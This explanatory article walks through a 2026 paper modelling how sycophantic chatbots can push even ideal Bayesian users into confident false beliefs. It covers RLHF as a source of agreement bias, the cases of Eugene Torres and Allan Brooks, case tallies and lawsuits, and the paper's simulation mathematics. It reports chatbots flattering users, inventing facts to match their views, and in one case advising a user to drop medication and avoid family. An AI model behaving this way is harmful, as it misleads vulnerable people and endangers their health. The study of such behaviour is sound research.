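# The MIT and University of Washington model of sycophantic chatbots and delusional spiraling

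## What problem does the paper address, and what did it find?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* is a 2026 paper about people who become sure of false and often grandiose ideas during long conversations with an AI chatbot. Its four authors built a mathematical model of such a conversation and simulated it thousands of times to test whether a chatbot's habit of agreeing could produce the false belief even in a user who makes no errors of reasoning. Kartik Chandra and Jonathan Ragan-Kelley work at the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Joshua Tenenbaum in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington in Seattle. According to the news site PPC Land, they submitted the first version on February 22, 2026. It appeared as a preprint,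 a paper released without waiting for peer review.

In the simulations, a user who follows the rules of probability exactly can still become at least 99% sure of something false, which Chandra and colleagues treat as catastrophic. If the user trusts the chatbot, this happens more often the more the chatbot tends to agree with her. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user that it may flatter her each lower the risk, but even together they don't eliminate it. The paper contains no theorem, and these results come from simulations of a deliberately simple setting.

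### Sycophancy and its origin in training

Sycophancy is a chatbot's bias towards agreeing with and validating what the user says. A sycophantic chatbot may praise a weak business plan, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or argue for whichever side of a quarrel the user has taken. The bias does most damage when someone asks the chatbot whether an idea is any good, because the reply looks like an independent opinion but depends on the user's own.

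Much of the bias comes from how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then shape its behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which estimates how much a person would like any given answer. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

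This procedure measures approval and has no step that measures truth directly. Approval is an unreliable guide to truth when the person judging cannot check a claim or enjoys hearing that she is right. The reward model picks up a slight preference for agreement from the human choices, and training then strengthens that preference because agreement can raise the score on almost any subject.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined this account in a 2023 study that Chandra and colleagues cite. They found in existing data on human preferences that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The study also found some sycophancy before the reinforcement learning began, so human approval is probably not the only source of the problem.

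Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports their argument that companies adjust chatbots to keep people talking for longer. This claim is much harder to establish because it is about intent. Training on approval would push a chatbot towards agreement even if the company had no such aim.

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

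A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user's confidence in a false claim rises over time. Chandra and colleagues introduce the problem with the cases of two men who went through one in 2025.

Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York with no history of mental illness, first used ChatGPT for office work and later asked it about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. According to a June 2025 New York Times article on his case, ChatGPT advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and keep away from friends and family, and he followed the advice.

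The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes how Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi because his son wanted a simple explanation. The exchange moved on to number theory, physics and new ways of describing the world mathematically. Eight hours in, Brooks asked whether he was crazy. ChatGPT replied that he sounded like someone "asking the kinds of questions that stretch the edges of human understanding." He became convinced he was close to a world-changing theory and tried to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Patriquin describes the supposed discovery as an equation that could bring down the global financial system. The episode lasted three weeks according to Patriquin and 30 days according to The Hustle. Brooks, too, had no history of mental illness. According to his later lawsuit,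 as reported by Fortune (2025), he had used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years.

Brooks's question about his own sanity shows the mechanism the paper models. He looked for an outside check on his idea, and the answer made him more confident. His next message gave the chatbot a bolder claim to agree with. Both men at some point suspected that the chatbot was flattering them.

After the spiral ended, Brooks confronted ChatGPT. By his account, it answered that it was built like a rocket ship with no return button and that keeping users engaged was its first priority. That answer is weak evidence of how OpenAI designs ChatGPT, because a chatbot's statements about its maker's priorities are unreliable, and a sycophantic chatbot is likely to agree with an angry user who accuses it of manipulation.

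### How many cases there are

The paper cites almost 300 cases gathered by the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, together with 14 deaths and five lawsuits. Patriquin put the group's count at more than 240 in late November 2025. By May 2026 it had reached 414 cases in 31 countries, according to a BBC report that Hiru News republished.

Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, founded the group in March 2025 while a relative was in a psychiatric hospital. The relative had spent the preceding weeks talking to a ChatGPT persona he believed was sentient. Brisson wrote two questionnaires and sent them to more than 100 people who had posted publicly about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them reported a hospitalization or death. Staff and volunteers have continued to search online forums and send questionnaires to the people affected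 or their relatives.

A tally built this way shows that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. The cases come from people who posted about their experience or whose families did, and the questionnaires rely on what respondents report, not on a doctor's examination. The rise from 240 to 414 in about half a year may be due as much to publicity as to any increase in harm. The group also has a stake in the matter, since it campaigns for changes to chatbots, refers people to lawyers, and hired Brooks, one of its best-known cases, as its first employee.

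OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis. The Hustle applied that share to a billion users and got about 700,000 people. Some of them would have been ill even if they had never used a chatbot, so the figure is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed.

The number of lawsuits depends on whether the count includes survivors as well as deaths. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists seven suits, some over deaths and others involving survivors, including Brooks's. All seven were filed against OpenAI on November 6, 2025. More suits have followed, including one reported in September 2026 by Prada (2026) in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*.

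### "AI psychosis" is a popular label

News reports often call these episodes "AI psychosis," a term that no diagnostic manual contains. Mental health experts described it as an informal label in an August 2025 Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also ran, and the Harvard Gazette (2026) calls it a media label in its introduction to an interview with the psychiatrist John Torous. Torous and two co-authors argue in The Lancet that the term covers several different things. They sort cases by the AI's role in a patient's delusion: it can set off the delusion, amplify an existing one, help compose it, or be its subject. Michigan Public (2026) found people using the related terms "AI delusions" and "spirals" just as loosely, for unhealthy emotional attachments and mental health crises as well as for breaks with reality.

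Doctors who treat such patients use established psychiatric terms. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. The man began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then moved on to deeply personal questions. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania (abnormally high mood and energy). He also had delusions of grandeur (a false belief in one's own exceptional importance) and of reference (a false belief that outside events carry a special personal meaning). He thought he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. Østergaard writes that ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, the man had no symptoms and held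 a full-time job.

Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a single case can't establish whether the chatbot use led to the illness or the illness led to the chatbot use. Mania can begin in a person's twenties without any chatbot use, and someone entering a manic episode may start writing to a chatbot day and night.

Chandra and colleagues use the phrase "AI psychosis" but model only one part of what it covers, growing confidence in a false belief. Their model leaves out mania, lost sleep and withdrawal from family, and they acknowledge that real cases often involve more than belief.

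### Belief as a number

To measure how confidence grows, the researchers used Bayesian probability, which expresses a degree of belief as a number between 0% and 100%. Someone who is 50% sure of a claim thinks it equally likely to be true or false. Her degree of belief before she sees new evidence is her prior, and her degree of belief afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule is the formula for calculating the posterior from the prior and the evidence.

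The size of the step depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a woman is 50% sure that a new medicine works, and then hears from a patient who took it and felt better. If 60% of patients feel better when the medicine works and 40% feel better when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio of the report is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5.

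The sum is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% gives odds of 1. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, which is 60%. One mildly favorable report has raised her estimate from 50% to 60%.

A second independent favorable report raises the odds to 2.25 to 1 and her belief to about 69%. A report from a patient who felt no better has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, so it cancels one favorable report. But if she hears twelve favorable reports and no unfavorable ones, the odds reach about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure.

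This assumes that she has the likelihood ratio right. If a friend passes on only the good reports, she would probably hear good news whether or not the medicine worked. The true likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and her belief should hardly change. If she doesn't know that her friend is filtering the reports, she will keep multiplying her odds by 1.5, and her confidence will have no basis even though her arithmetic is correct.

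### Why the authors chose an ideal reasoner

An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to every piece of evidence. She forgets nothing, makes no arithmetic mistakes and gives no extra weight to what she wants to be true. Nobody reasons like this, and Chandra and colleagues do not suggest that Torres or Brooks did.

The researchers simulated a user who is not gullible, lazy or careless to test the intuitive explanation that people spiral because they have these faults. If this user can still spiral, the faults are not necessary for spiraling. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp used the same strategy to study disagreement in 2014. They showed that two people who see the same evidence can move further apart in their beliefs while both follow Bayes' rule. Psychologists had often read this divergence as a sign of bias.

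An idealized user also makes it easier to isolate a cause. The researchers can hold her reasoning fixed, change only how often the chatbot tries to validate her, and attribute any systematic difference in the results to sycophancy. Records of real conversations rarely allow such a clean comparison, because people who talk to a chatbot for weeks may differ from everyone else in ways that affect the results.

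The model assumes flawless reasoning, so it can show that sycophancy can produce a spiral, but not how much of Brooks's spiral came from sycophancy and how much from hope, exhaustion or the appeal of being a genius.

The word "ideal" describes only how the user handles evidence, so her starting assumptions can still be false. In the paper's first simulations, she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

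## How does the model represent a conversation?

The model represents a conversation as a series of rounds in which a user and a chatbot ("the bot") exchange messages about one yes-or-no fact, which Chandra and colleagues call H. In their running example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. In the simulations, H = 1 is always true and H = 0 is always false. Swapping the labels would give the same results, because the user initially gives each possibility a 50% probability and the evidence is equally strong in both directions.

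The bot is the user's only source of information, so her belief changes only when it replies.

### One round in four steps

1. The user voices an opinion about H, drawn at random from her current belief.
2. The bot privately draws k facts that bear on H.
3. The bot picks a reply, which states a value for one of those facts.
4. The user updates her belief about H by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from the new belief.

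In the first step, a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe has a 70% chance of voicing that view and a 30% chance of voicing the opposite one. The view she voices is H*, which is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "dangerous". The bot receives only H*, not her degree of confidence, so a hesitant remark counts as much as a firm one. Chandra and colleagues give "I'm having doubts about the flu shot" as an example of H* = 0. A user who says that her parents think vaccines are dangerous, but that she isn't so sure, has voiced H* = 1.

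The facts in the second step are like the day's headlines. Each is the answer, 1 or 0, to a small question, such as whether a new study found a link between vaccines and autism. In the simulations, each fact has a 3/5 chance of being 1 if H = 1 and a 2/5 chance if H = 0, so it is mild evidence that H has the same value. Vaccines are safe in this imaginary world, but about two headlines in five still look bad for them. The bot draws new facts every round.

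Both the user and the bot know these probabilities, but the bot doesn't need to know whether H is 1 or 0. It has the day's headlines and knows which value of H each one supports, which is enough for either of its two ways of replying.

### How the bot picks its reply

The model represents a reply as a pair (i, d), meaning the claim that fact number i has the value d. The claim can be false because the bot supplies d itself.

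The impartial strategy picks one of the k facts at random and reports it truthfully. If Dᵢ is the true value of fact i, then:

impartial reply = (i, Dᵢ), where each i from 1 to k has probability 1/k

The sycophantic strategy picks whichever reply will most increase the user's belief in the view she has just voiced:

sycophantic reply = the (i, d) that maximizes p(H = H* | reply)

The expression p(H = H* | reply) is how strongly the user believes her voiced view after reading the reply. The bot searches over every fact and both values of each, and chooses a claim regardless of whether it is true. Chandra and colleagues also simulate a factual sycophant, which follows the same rule but chooses only from true claims.

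The simulation's probabilities make the sycophantic formula simple. Any report of 1 raises the user's belief in H = 1 by the same amount, whichever fact it concerns, and any report of 0 lowers it by the same amount. So the bot reports a 1 to a user who voiced H = 1 and a 0 to a user who voiced H = 0. The best reply is the same however confident the user is, so the bot can choose it without that information. The reply can be true if one of the day's facts happens to have that value.

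In every round, the bot replies sycophantically with probability π, the sycophancy rate, and impartially with probability 1 − π. At π = 0.3, about 30 replies in a 100-round conversation are sycophantic. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found sycophantic behavior in about 58% of their tests of leading models at the time. Chandra and colleagues cite that work in roughly estimating π at 50% to 70%.

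Under either strategy, the bot isn't trying to persuade the user that H is 0 or that H is 1. The sycophantic rule depends only on the opinion she has voiced in the current round. If she says that vaccines are dangerous and then, in the next round, that they are safe, the bot supports each claim in turn. It doesn't plan beyond the next message. Any lasting false belief therefore comes from the interaction between the user and the bot, and the authors describe it as an emergent result.

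### How the user updates her belief

The user knows how likely each fact is under H = 1 and under H = 0. She also needs an assumption about how the bot chooses what to report, because the same headline means something different from an impartial reporter than from a flatterer. The paper writes the bot's real behavior as p and the user's idea of it as p′, and the two can differ. Her belief after round t is:

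new belief in H ∝ p′(reply | D₁, …, Dₖ) × p(D₁, …, Dₖ | H) × old belief in H

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so she calculates the right-hand side for H = 1 and for H = 0, then scales the two results to add up to 100%. She sees the reply but not the underlying facts, so she sums the first two terms over all possible values of the facts.

A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial, which amounts to setting π = 0 in p′. The sum then shrinks to one short expression:

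p(reply = (i, d) | H) = 1/k × p(Dᵢ = d | H)

The factor 1/k is the same for H = 1 and H = 0, so it cancels when she compares them, leaving the likelihood ratio of a single fact, which is the same size as in the medicine example. She multiplies her odds on H = 1 by 1.5 after a report of 1 and divides them by 1.5 after a report of 0.

The user assumes the bot is impartial and gives every other value of π zero probability, so nothing in the conversation can correct her assumption. Chandra and colleagues later replace her with an informed user, who estimates π along with H.

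The model has to keep the real bot separate from the bot the user imagines. This is awkward to program in an ordinary language, where it is easy to mix up what is true with what somebody believes. The researchers used memo, a programming language that three of them had helped design for modeling how people reason about one another. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) explain its main commands in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. A programmer uses "chooses" to list an agent's options and their probabilities, "thinks" to give one agent a private model of another, and "observes" to update an agent's beliefs to fit what the agent has seen. Memo keeps an agent's belief about someone else's choice separate from the choice itself, and it won't run a program in which an agent acts on information the agent couldn't have.

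### A worked round: the flu shot

Suppose k = 2 and the user is 50% sure that vaccines are safe. The first of the day's two facts is the result of a new study of vaccines and autism, and the second is a news report about a child who has had this year's flu shot. In the paper's simulations, a report of 1 supports safety and a report of 0 supports the false claim that vaccines are dangerous. The paper's version of this example reverses that coding and uses 1 for the headline that looks bad for vaccines.

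The user voices a doubt about the flu shot, so H* = 0. Her belief was at 50%, so she was equally likely to have voiced the opposite view. The bot then draws the day's facts: the study found no link (D₁ = 1), and the child had a severe allergic reaction (D₂ = 0). The bot could make four different claims about these facts.

| Possible reply | True that day? | User's belief that vaccines are dangerous afterwards |
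|---|---|---|
| The study found no link to autism (1) | Yes | 40% |
| The study found a link to autism (0) | No | 60% |
| The child had a mildly sore arm (1) | No | 40% |
| The child had a severe allergic reaction (0) | Yes | 60% |

When the bot replies impartially, it is equally likely to report either of the two true facts. If it reports the study, the user's belief in danger falls to 40%, and if it reports the allergic reaction, her belief rises to 60%. When it replies sycophantically, it chooses a reply that raises her belief to 60%. It can report the real allergic reaction or invent a link to autism, and both fit the rule equally well because the naive user finds them equally convincing.

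If the bot's sycophancy rate is 0.8, the chance that she receives a report in favor of danger is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. An impartial bot with the same two headlines would give her such a report 50% of the time.

If she does receive one, she enters the second round 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous and voices that view with a probability of 60%. There is a 40% chance that she voices the other view instead, in which case a sycophantic reply would support the view that vaccines are safe and bring her back to 50%.

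### The settings, and what counts as a spiral

In their main simulations, Chandra and colleagues varied only the sycophancy rate, the type of bot and the type of user.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| User's starting belief in H = 1 | 50% |
| Facts drawn in each round (k) | 2 |
| Chance that a fact is 1 if H = 1 | 3/5 |
| Chance that a fact is 1 if H = 0 | 2/5 |
| Rounds in a conversation | 100 |
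| Sycophancy rate (π) | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Conversations simulated for each π | 10,000 |

The researchers chose two facts per round for convenience, and they describe the values as arbitrary but plausible. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of the eleven values of π, or 110,000 for each combination of bot and user. A rate measured from 10,000 conversations has a margin of error of about one percentage point when it is near 50% and about 0.2 points when it is near 1%, so the researchers can detect fairly small effects of sycophancy.

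For the model, they define a delusional spiral simply as a rising belief in H = 0. This is a loose description, since belief in a simulated conversation moves up and down, and even one unlucky report from an impartial bot would raise it. What they count is the catastrophic spiral, which has a precise definition:

belief in H = 0 ≥ 1 − ε at some point within T rounds

Here ε (epsilon) is 1% and T is 100, so the user has to become at least 99% sure of the false claim before the conversation ends. The threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act dangerously on a false belief, such as by canceling a vaccination appointment.

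The definition counts a conversation as catastrophic even if the user later recovers, because she only has to reach 99% confidence in a false belief once. It doesn't count a user whom the bot has flattered into near certainty about something true, even though she may have heard just as many sycophantic replies and her confidence may be just as poorly founded.

### The running count

A short calculation from the paper's settings gives the naive user's belief at any moment without simulating anything. A report of 1 and a report of 0 cancel out, so only the difference between their numbers matters. Let n be the number of reports favoring H = 1 minus the number favoring H = 0. Since she starts at odds of 1, then:

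odds on H = 1 = 1.5ⁿ

belief in H = 1 = 1.5ⁿ ÷ (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

The count starts at zero and moves up or down by one in every round. When it is negative, more reports have supported the false claim than the true one.

| Running count n | Odds against the truth | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| −1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| −2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69.2% |
| −4 | 5.1 to 1 | 83.5% |
| −8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96.2% |
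| −11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| −12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

A catastrophic spiral requires a 99% belief in the false claim, or odds of 99 to 1. Reaching those odds takes at least 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one, so a spiral can't happen in fewer than 12 rounds.

Most of the change in the user's belief comes early. The first unfavorable report adds ten percentage points to her belief in the false claim, while moving the count from −11 to −12 adds less than half a point. At a count of −4, she is still far from the 99% threshold but already voices the false view about five times in six.

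The order of the reports doesn't affect what she believes. Twelve unfavorable reports in a row take her to 99.2%, and so do 26 unfavorable reports out of 40, or 46 out of 80. So in a long conversation, the replies need to favor the false claim only modestly more often than the true one to bring her to that level.

The logarithm of the odds (log-odds) grows with n by about 0.41 per report. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) also models sycophancy using log-odds, but it lets the user's belief change continuously and includes a pull back towards her usual outlook, which acts even when she isn't talking to the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues include no such pull, so a simulated user who stopped talking to the chatbot at a count of −8 would remain 96.2% sure of the false claim indefinitely.

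The count also leaves out the user's own messages. Someone reading the transcript could notice that the bot's replies matched the user's opinions suspiciously often. The naive user doesn't use this pattern, and adds each report to her total as if the bot would have said the same thing whatever opinion she had expressed.

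## Why does a rational user who trusts the chatbot spiral?

Chandra and colleagues first simulated conversations between the naive user, who assumes that the bot is impartial, and the hallucinating sycophant, which says whatever best supports the view she has just voiced. When the bot was impartial (π = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became more frequent as π rose, and at π = 1, when every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. The increase was already statistically significant at π = 0.1, which means about ten sycophantic replies in a 100-round conversation.

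The researchers also plotted ten randomly chosen conversations at π = 0.8. All ten users began at 50%, but some quickly became nearly certain of the truth, while others became nearly certain of the false claim just as quickly. The users reasoned identically and the bot followed the same rule throughout, so the two groups differed only by chance, in which opinions the users voiced and which facts the bot drew.

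The paper reports only simulations, but its settings are simple enough that most of these rates can be calculated directly. The calculation uses a running count, which is the number of reports for the truth minus the number against it. A catastrophic spiral happens when this count reaches −12.

### The risk from an impartial bot

An impartial report has a 60% chance of favoring the truth, which raises the count by one. Otherwise, the count falls by one. This is the same problem as finding the chance that a gambler ever goes broke if she starts with $12 and bets $1 at a time, with a 60% chance of winning each bet.

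Let x be the chance that the count ever falls one step below its present level. The next report may be unfavorable, which has a probability of 0.4 and completes the fall at once. If it is favorable, the count has to fall two steps, which has a probability of x². So:

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The equation has two solutions, 2/3 and 1, and 2/3 is the right one because the count tends to rise. Falling 12 steps means falling one step 12 times, so:

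chance of ever reaching −12 = (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.8%

*Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) derives the general formula (q/p)ᵇ for the chance of falling b steps when each step goes up with probability p and down with probability q. The formula applies to a conversation with no time limit. Over 100 rounds, the chance is about 0.7%, or roughly 70 of the 10,000 simulated conversations. About 88% of the impartial bot's users become at least 99% sure of the truth within the same 100 rounds.

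The baseline would be low even with other kinds of facts. *A Good check on the Bayes factor* (Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers, 2024) describes a universal bound on misleading evidence, under which the probability of getting evidence that favors a false hypothesis by 100 to 1 is at most 1%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that, by a related result called Ville's inequality, the same limit applies to the chance of ever crossing that threshold, however long the sequence of evidence runs. A user who starts at 50% and reads honest evidence correctly therefore has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false.

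The bound holds only if the evidence really arises with the probabilities she assigns to it. The naive user's assumption about the bot is wrong whenever π is above zero, which is how her rate of catastrophic spirals can rise from under 1% to 50% without any error in her arithmetic. (Whether someone with such an assumption should count as an ideal reasoner is a separate dispute.)

### How her opinion changes the evidence

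Let p be the user's belief in the truth. She voices the true view with probability p, and a sycophantic reply always supports the view she has voiced. An impartial reply favors the truth with a probability of 0.6 whatever she thinks. Combining the two gives:

chance that a report favors the truth = 0.6(1 − π) + πp

The second term causes the problem because it makes the evidence depend on what she already believes. The chance stays at 60% throughout a conversation with an impartial bot, but rises and falls with her belief when the sycophancy rate is 0.8.

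| Running count | Belief in the truth | Chance that the next report favors the truth (π = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 83.5% | 79% |
| +2 | 69.2% | 67% |
| +1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 52% |
| −1 | 40% | 44% |
| −2 | 30.8% | 37% |
| −4 | 16.5% | 25% |
| −8 | 3.8% | 15% |

A user who is 60% sure of the truth hears the same mix of reports from a sycophantic bot as from an impartial one. The sycophantic bot speeds up her learning if she is more confident than that and holds her back if she is less confident. She doesn't notice either effect because she thinks her opinion doesn't influence what the bot tells her.

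When the chance of a favorable report drops below 50%, the average reply pushes her further towards the false claim. Setting the formula equal to 0.5 and solving for p gives the tipping point:

0.6(1 − π) + πp = 0.5

p = 0.6 − 0.1/π

At a sycophancy rate of π = 0.8, the tipping point is a 47.5% belief in the truth. The user starts at 50%, only just above it, and her first reply has a 48% chance of being unfavorable. If it is, her belief in the truth falls to 40%, and the chance of another unfavorable reply rises to 56%. A second unfavorable reply raises that chance to 63%, and after four it is 75%. A favorable first reply starts the same process in the other direction. This explains the split between the ten conversations the researchers plotted. By calculation, about 44% of users become at least 99% sure of the false claim, and the other 56% become just as sure of the truth.

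Past the tipping point, a user's belief moves toward the false claim only on average, so she can still return if she happens to voice the true view a few times or the bot happens to give her some impartial reports. Her chances of returning shrink as her confidence in the false claim grows.

How strongly the bot supports a voiced opinion also matters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a milder sycophant, which gives the user an example of what she could expect to see if her stated view were true. With the probabilities that Chandra and colleagues use, such a bot would support her voiced view 60% of the time, while theirs always does when it replies sycophantically. Suppose a user is 60% sure of the false claim. By calculation, one more reply changes her confidence in it, on average, as follows:

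- An impartial bot lowers it to 57.7%.
- The milder sycophant leaves it at 60%.
- The hallucinating sycophant at π = 1 raises it to 61.5%.

*A Rational Analysis* shows for the general case that an exchange with the milder bot doesn't change the average probability users assign to any particular hypothesis. But each user still takes the replies as real evidence and moves towards certainty one way or the other. If users start at 50%, the average stays there, so about half of them would eventually become sure of the false claim.

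### The threshold at one in six

The formula for the tipping point gives zero at π = 1/6 and a negative number below that. A belief can't be negative, so a bot that is sycophantic less than one time in six has no tipping point. Even a user completely sure of the false claim would hear more reports for the truth than against it, because the impartial replies would outweigh the sycophantic ones.

At π = 0.1, for example, at least 54% of reports favor the truth whatever the user believes. By calculation, about 3% of users still reach 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds, compared with 0.7% for the impartial bot. They do so through bad luck, which the sycophantic replies make more likely, and then tend to recover slowly. Recovering from a count of −12 to a belief of 50% takes about 135 rounds on average, which is longer than the simulated conversation, so an unlucky user may well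 be badly wrong when it ends.

When π is above 1/6, a false belief can sustain itself. At π = 0.2, the tipping point is a 10% belief in the truth, so the average reply pushes the user further from the truth only when she is more than 90% sure of the false claim. Even then the effect is weak, and a user who has become 99% sure has a better than even chance of dropping below 90% again at some point. At π = 0.5, the tipping point is a 40% belief in the truth, which is exactly where her belief falls after a single unfavorable report. At π = 0.8, a user who has become 99% sure of the false claim has almost no chance of coming back.

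The figure of 1/6 comes from the strength of the evidence in the simulations and is not a safety limit for real chatbots. If a truthful report favored the truth with probability a, the threshold would be:

π = 1 − 1/(2a)

With a = 0.6 this is 1/6, so the bot could be sycophantic in up to about 17% of its replies before a false belief could sustain itself. The limit rises to 29% if the facts are clearer (a = 0.7) and falls to 9% if they are murkier (a = 0.55). The model therefore implies that sycophancy is most dangerous on questions where honest evidence is weak or mixed. The supposed discoveries and hidden realities in the reported cases may be such questions, since a user can find little outside evidence that bears directly on them.

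Ghosh and colleagues also find a threshold in their continuous model. Their measure of sycophancy, a, is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. For a user with no prior leaning, a second quantity, r, sets how strongly her belief returns to neutral. Her belief settles back to neutral when a is below 2r, but when a is above 2r, neutral becomes unstable and her belief moves to one of two lasting states, one on each side of the question. Her own skepticism protects her in this model, while the user in the MIT and Washington model depends on the bot's impartial replies.

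Beyond the threshold, a self-sustaining belief keeps growing towards 100% in Chandra and colleagues' model, but in Ghosh and colleagues' model it stops growing where the user's skepticism balances the flattery. Solving the Ghosh equation with r = 0.5 gives a steady confidence of about 84% when sycophancy is 50% above the threshold. A steady confidence of 99% requires sycophancy nearly 11 times the threshold. Both models predict that beliefs can lock in, but passing the threshold in the Ghosh model doesn't necessarily mean the user becomes nearly certain.

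In a follow-up, *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) object that earlier models leave the user alone with the chatbot. They connect many users in a social network and add a small group of well-connected "teachers" who move steadily towards the truth. The network stayed in the false state without teachers, but its average opinion eventually left that state when they were included. The result shows how outside contact could end a self-sustaining belief. However, the equations fix the teachers' progress in advance, so other users cannot influence them, and the model probably makes recovery look easier than it is.

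The same paper describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction. Chandra and colleagues keep π fixed during a conversation. If π could rise as the user showed that she liked agreement, a chatbot might start below the threshold and later pass it.

### Does the first opinion decide the outcome?

Chandra and colleagues explain that the rate is one half at π = 1 because the user no longer receives any information about the world. They add that she is equally likely to end up believing either side, "based on the opinion they first expressed." PPC Land likewise wrote that the opinion she happened to voice first determined the result.

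The first part of the explanation is right. At π = 1, the chance of a favorable report equals the user's belief in the truth, so the tipping point is 50%. She starts at 50%, so neither side has an advantage. But the claim about her first opinion is too strong.

As in the flu-shot example, one supportive reply leaves her with a 40% chance of voicing the opposite view in the next round. If she does, the bot's agreement returns her to 50%, with no trace of her first opinion left. Following every such path, by applying Sigman's method of conditioning on the next step to a chance that changes with the count, gives these results:

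| Replies so far (π = 1) | Chance of ending up certain of the view they support |
|---|---|
| One | 74% |
| Two, both for the same view | 90% |
| Three, all for the same view | 97% |

Once a user voices a first opinion, the odds that they will end up certain of it rise from even to about three to one, so roughly a quarter of users end up certain of the opposite. The outcome is usually settled within the first several rounds, and a user who has voiced the same view three times in a row is very unlikely to abandon it. In the model, a correction would do the most good at the beginning, when one contrary report is enough to cancel the one before it.

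### A bot that invents at random

A hallucinating sycophant harms the user by replacing true reports with inventions and by fitting those inventions to her opinion. To separate the two effects, the researchers simulated a second bot that invents just as often, but whose inventions don't depend on her opinion. With probability π it picks one of the facts and a value for it at random, and otherwise it replies impartially.

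Half of the random inventions favor the truth, so the chance that one of this bot's reports does so is:

0.6(1 − π) + 0.5π

The random bot's formula is the sycophant's with p fixed at 0.5. The two bots therefore behave alike towards a user who is 50% sure, and both begin the conversation with the same chance of misleading her. They differ only once her belief has moved, because the sycophant's inventions then lean towards whichever side she is on, while the random bot's remain evenly divided. Any difference in their rates of catastrophic spiraling comes entirely from this feedback.

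In the simulations, random invention caused some spirals, but the sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more at every value of π above zero. The gap can be calculated from the settings.

| Sycophancy or invention rate (π) | Catastrophic spirals within 100 rounds, sycophant | Catastrophic spirals within 100 rounds, random bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 2% |
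| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |

At π = 0.8, replacing true reports with random ones raises the rate of spiraling from 0.7% to 14%, and fitting them to the user's opinion raises it to 44%. This feedback accounts for most of the increase, and for an even larger share at π = 0.5. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that π is between 0.5 and 0.7 for real chatbots, and in that range 31% to 40% of the naive users in the model spiral. These rates are for simulated people with no other source of information, so they don't predict what share of ChatGPT users would spiral.

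The researchers compared results across values of π and between the bots, and concluded that sycophancy is a cause of delusional spiraling. This conclusion is well supported within the model because they varied only the sycophancy, and the random bot rules out the possibility that any equally unreliable source would have done as much damage. Only evidence from people can show whether sycophancy has the same effect on them.

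Which bot leads more users to become 99% sure of the false claim depends on how long the conversation lasts. At π = 1, the random bot's reports are equally likely to move the user's count up or down, and a count that moves this way eventually reaches every number, including −12. In an endless conversation, all of the random bot's users would be 99% sure of the false claim at some point, compared with half of the sycophant's. By calculation, the random bot would overtake the sycophant after a little over 300 rounds.

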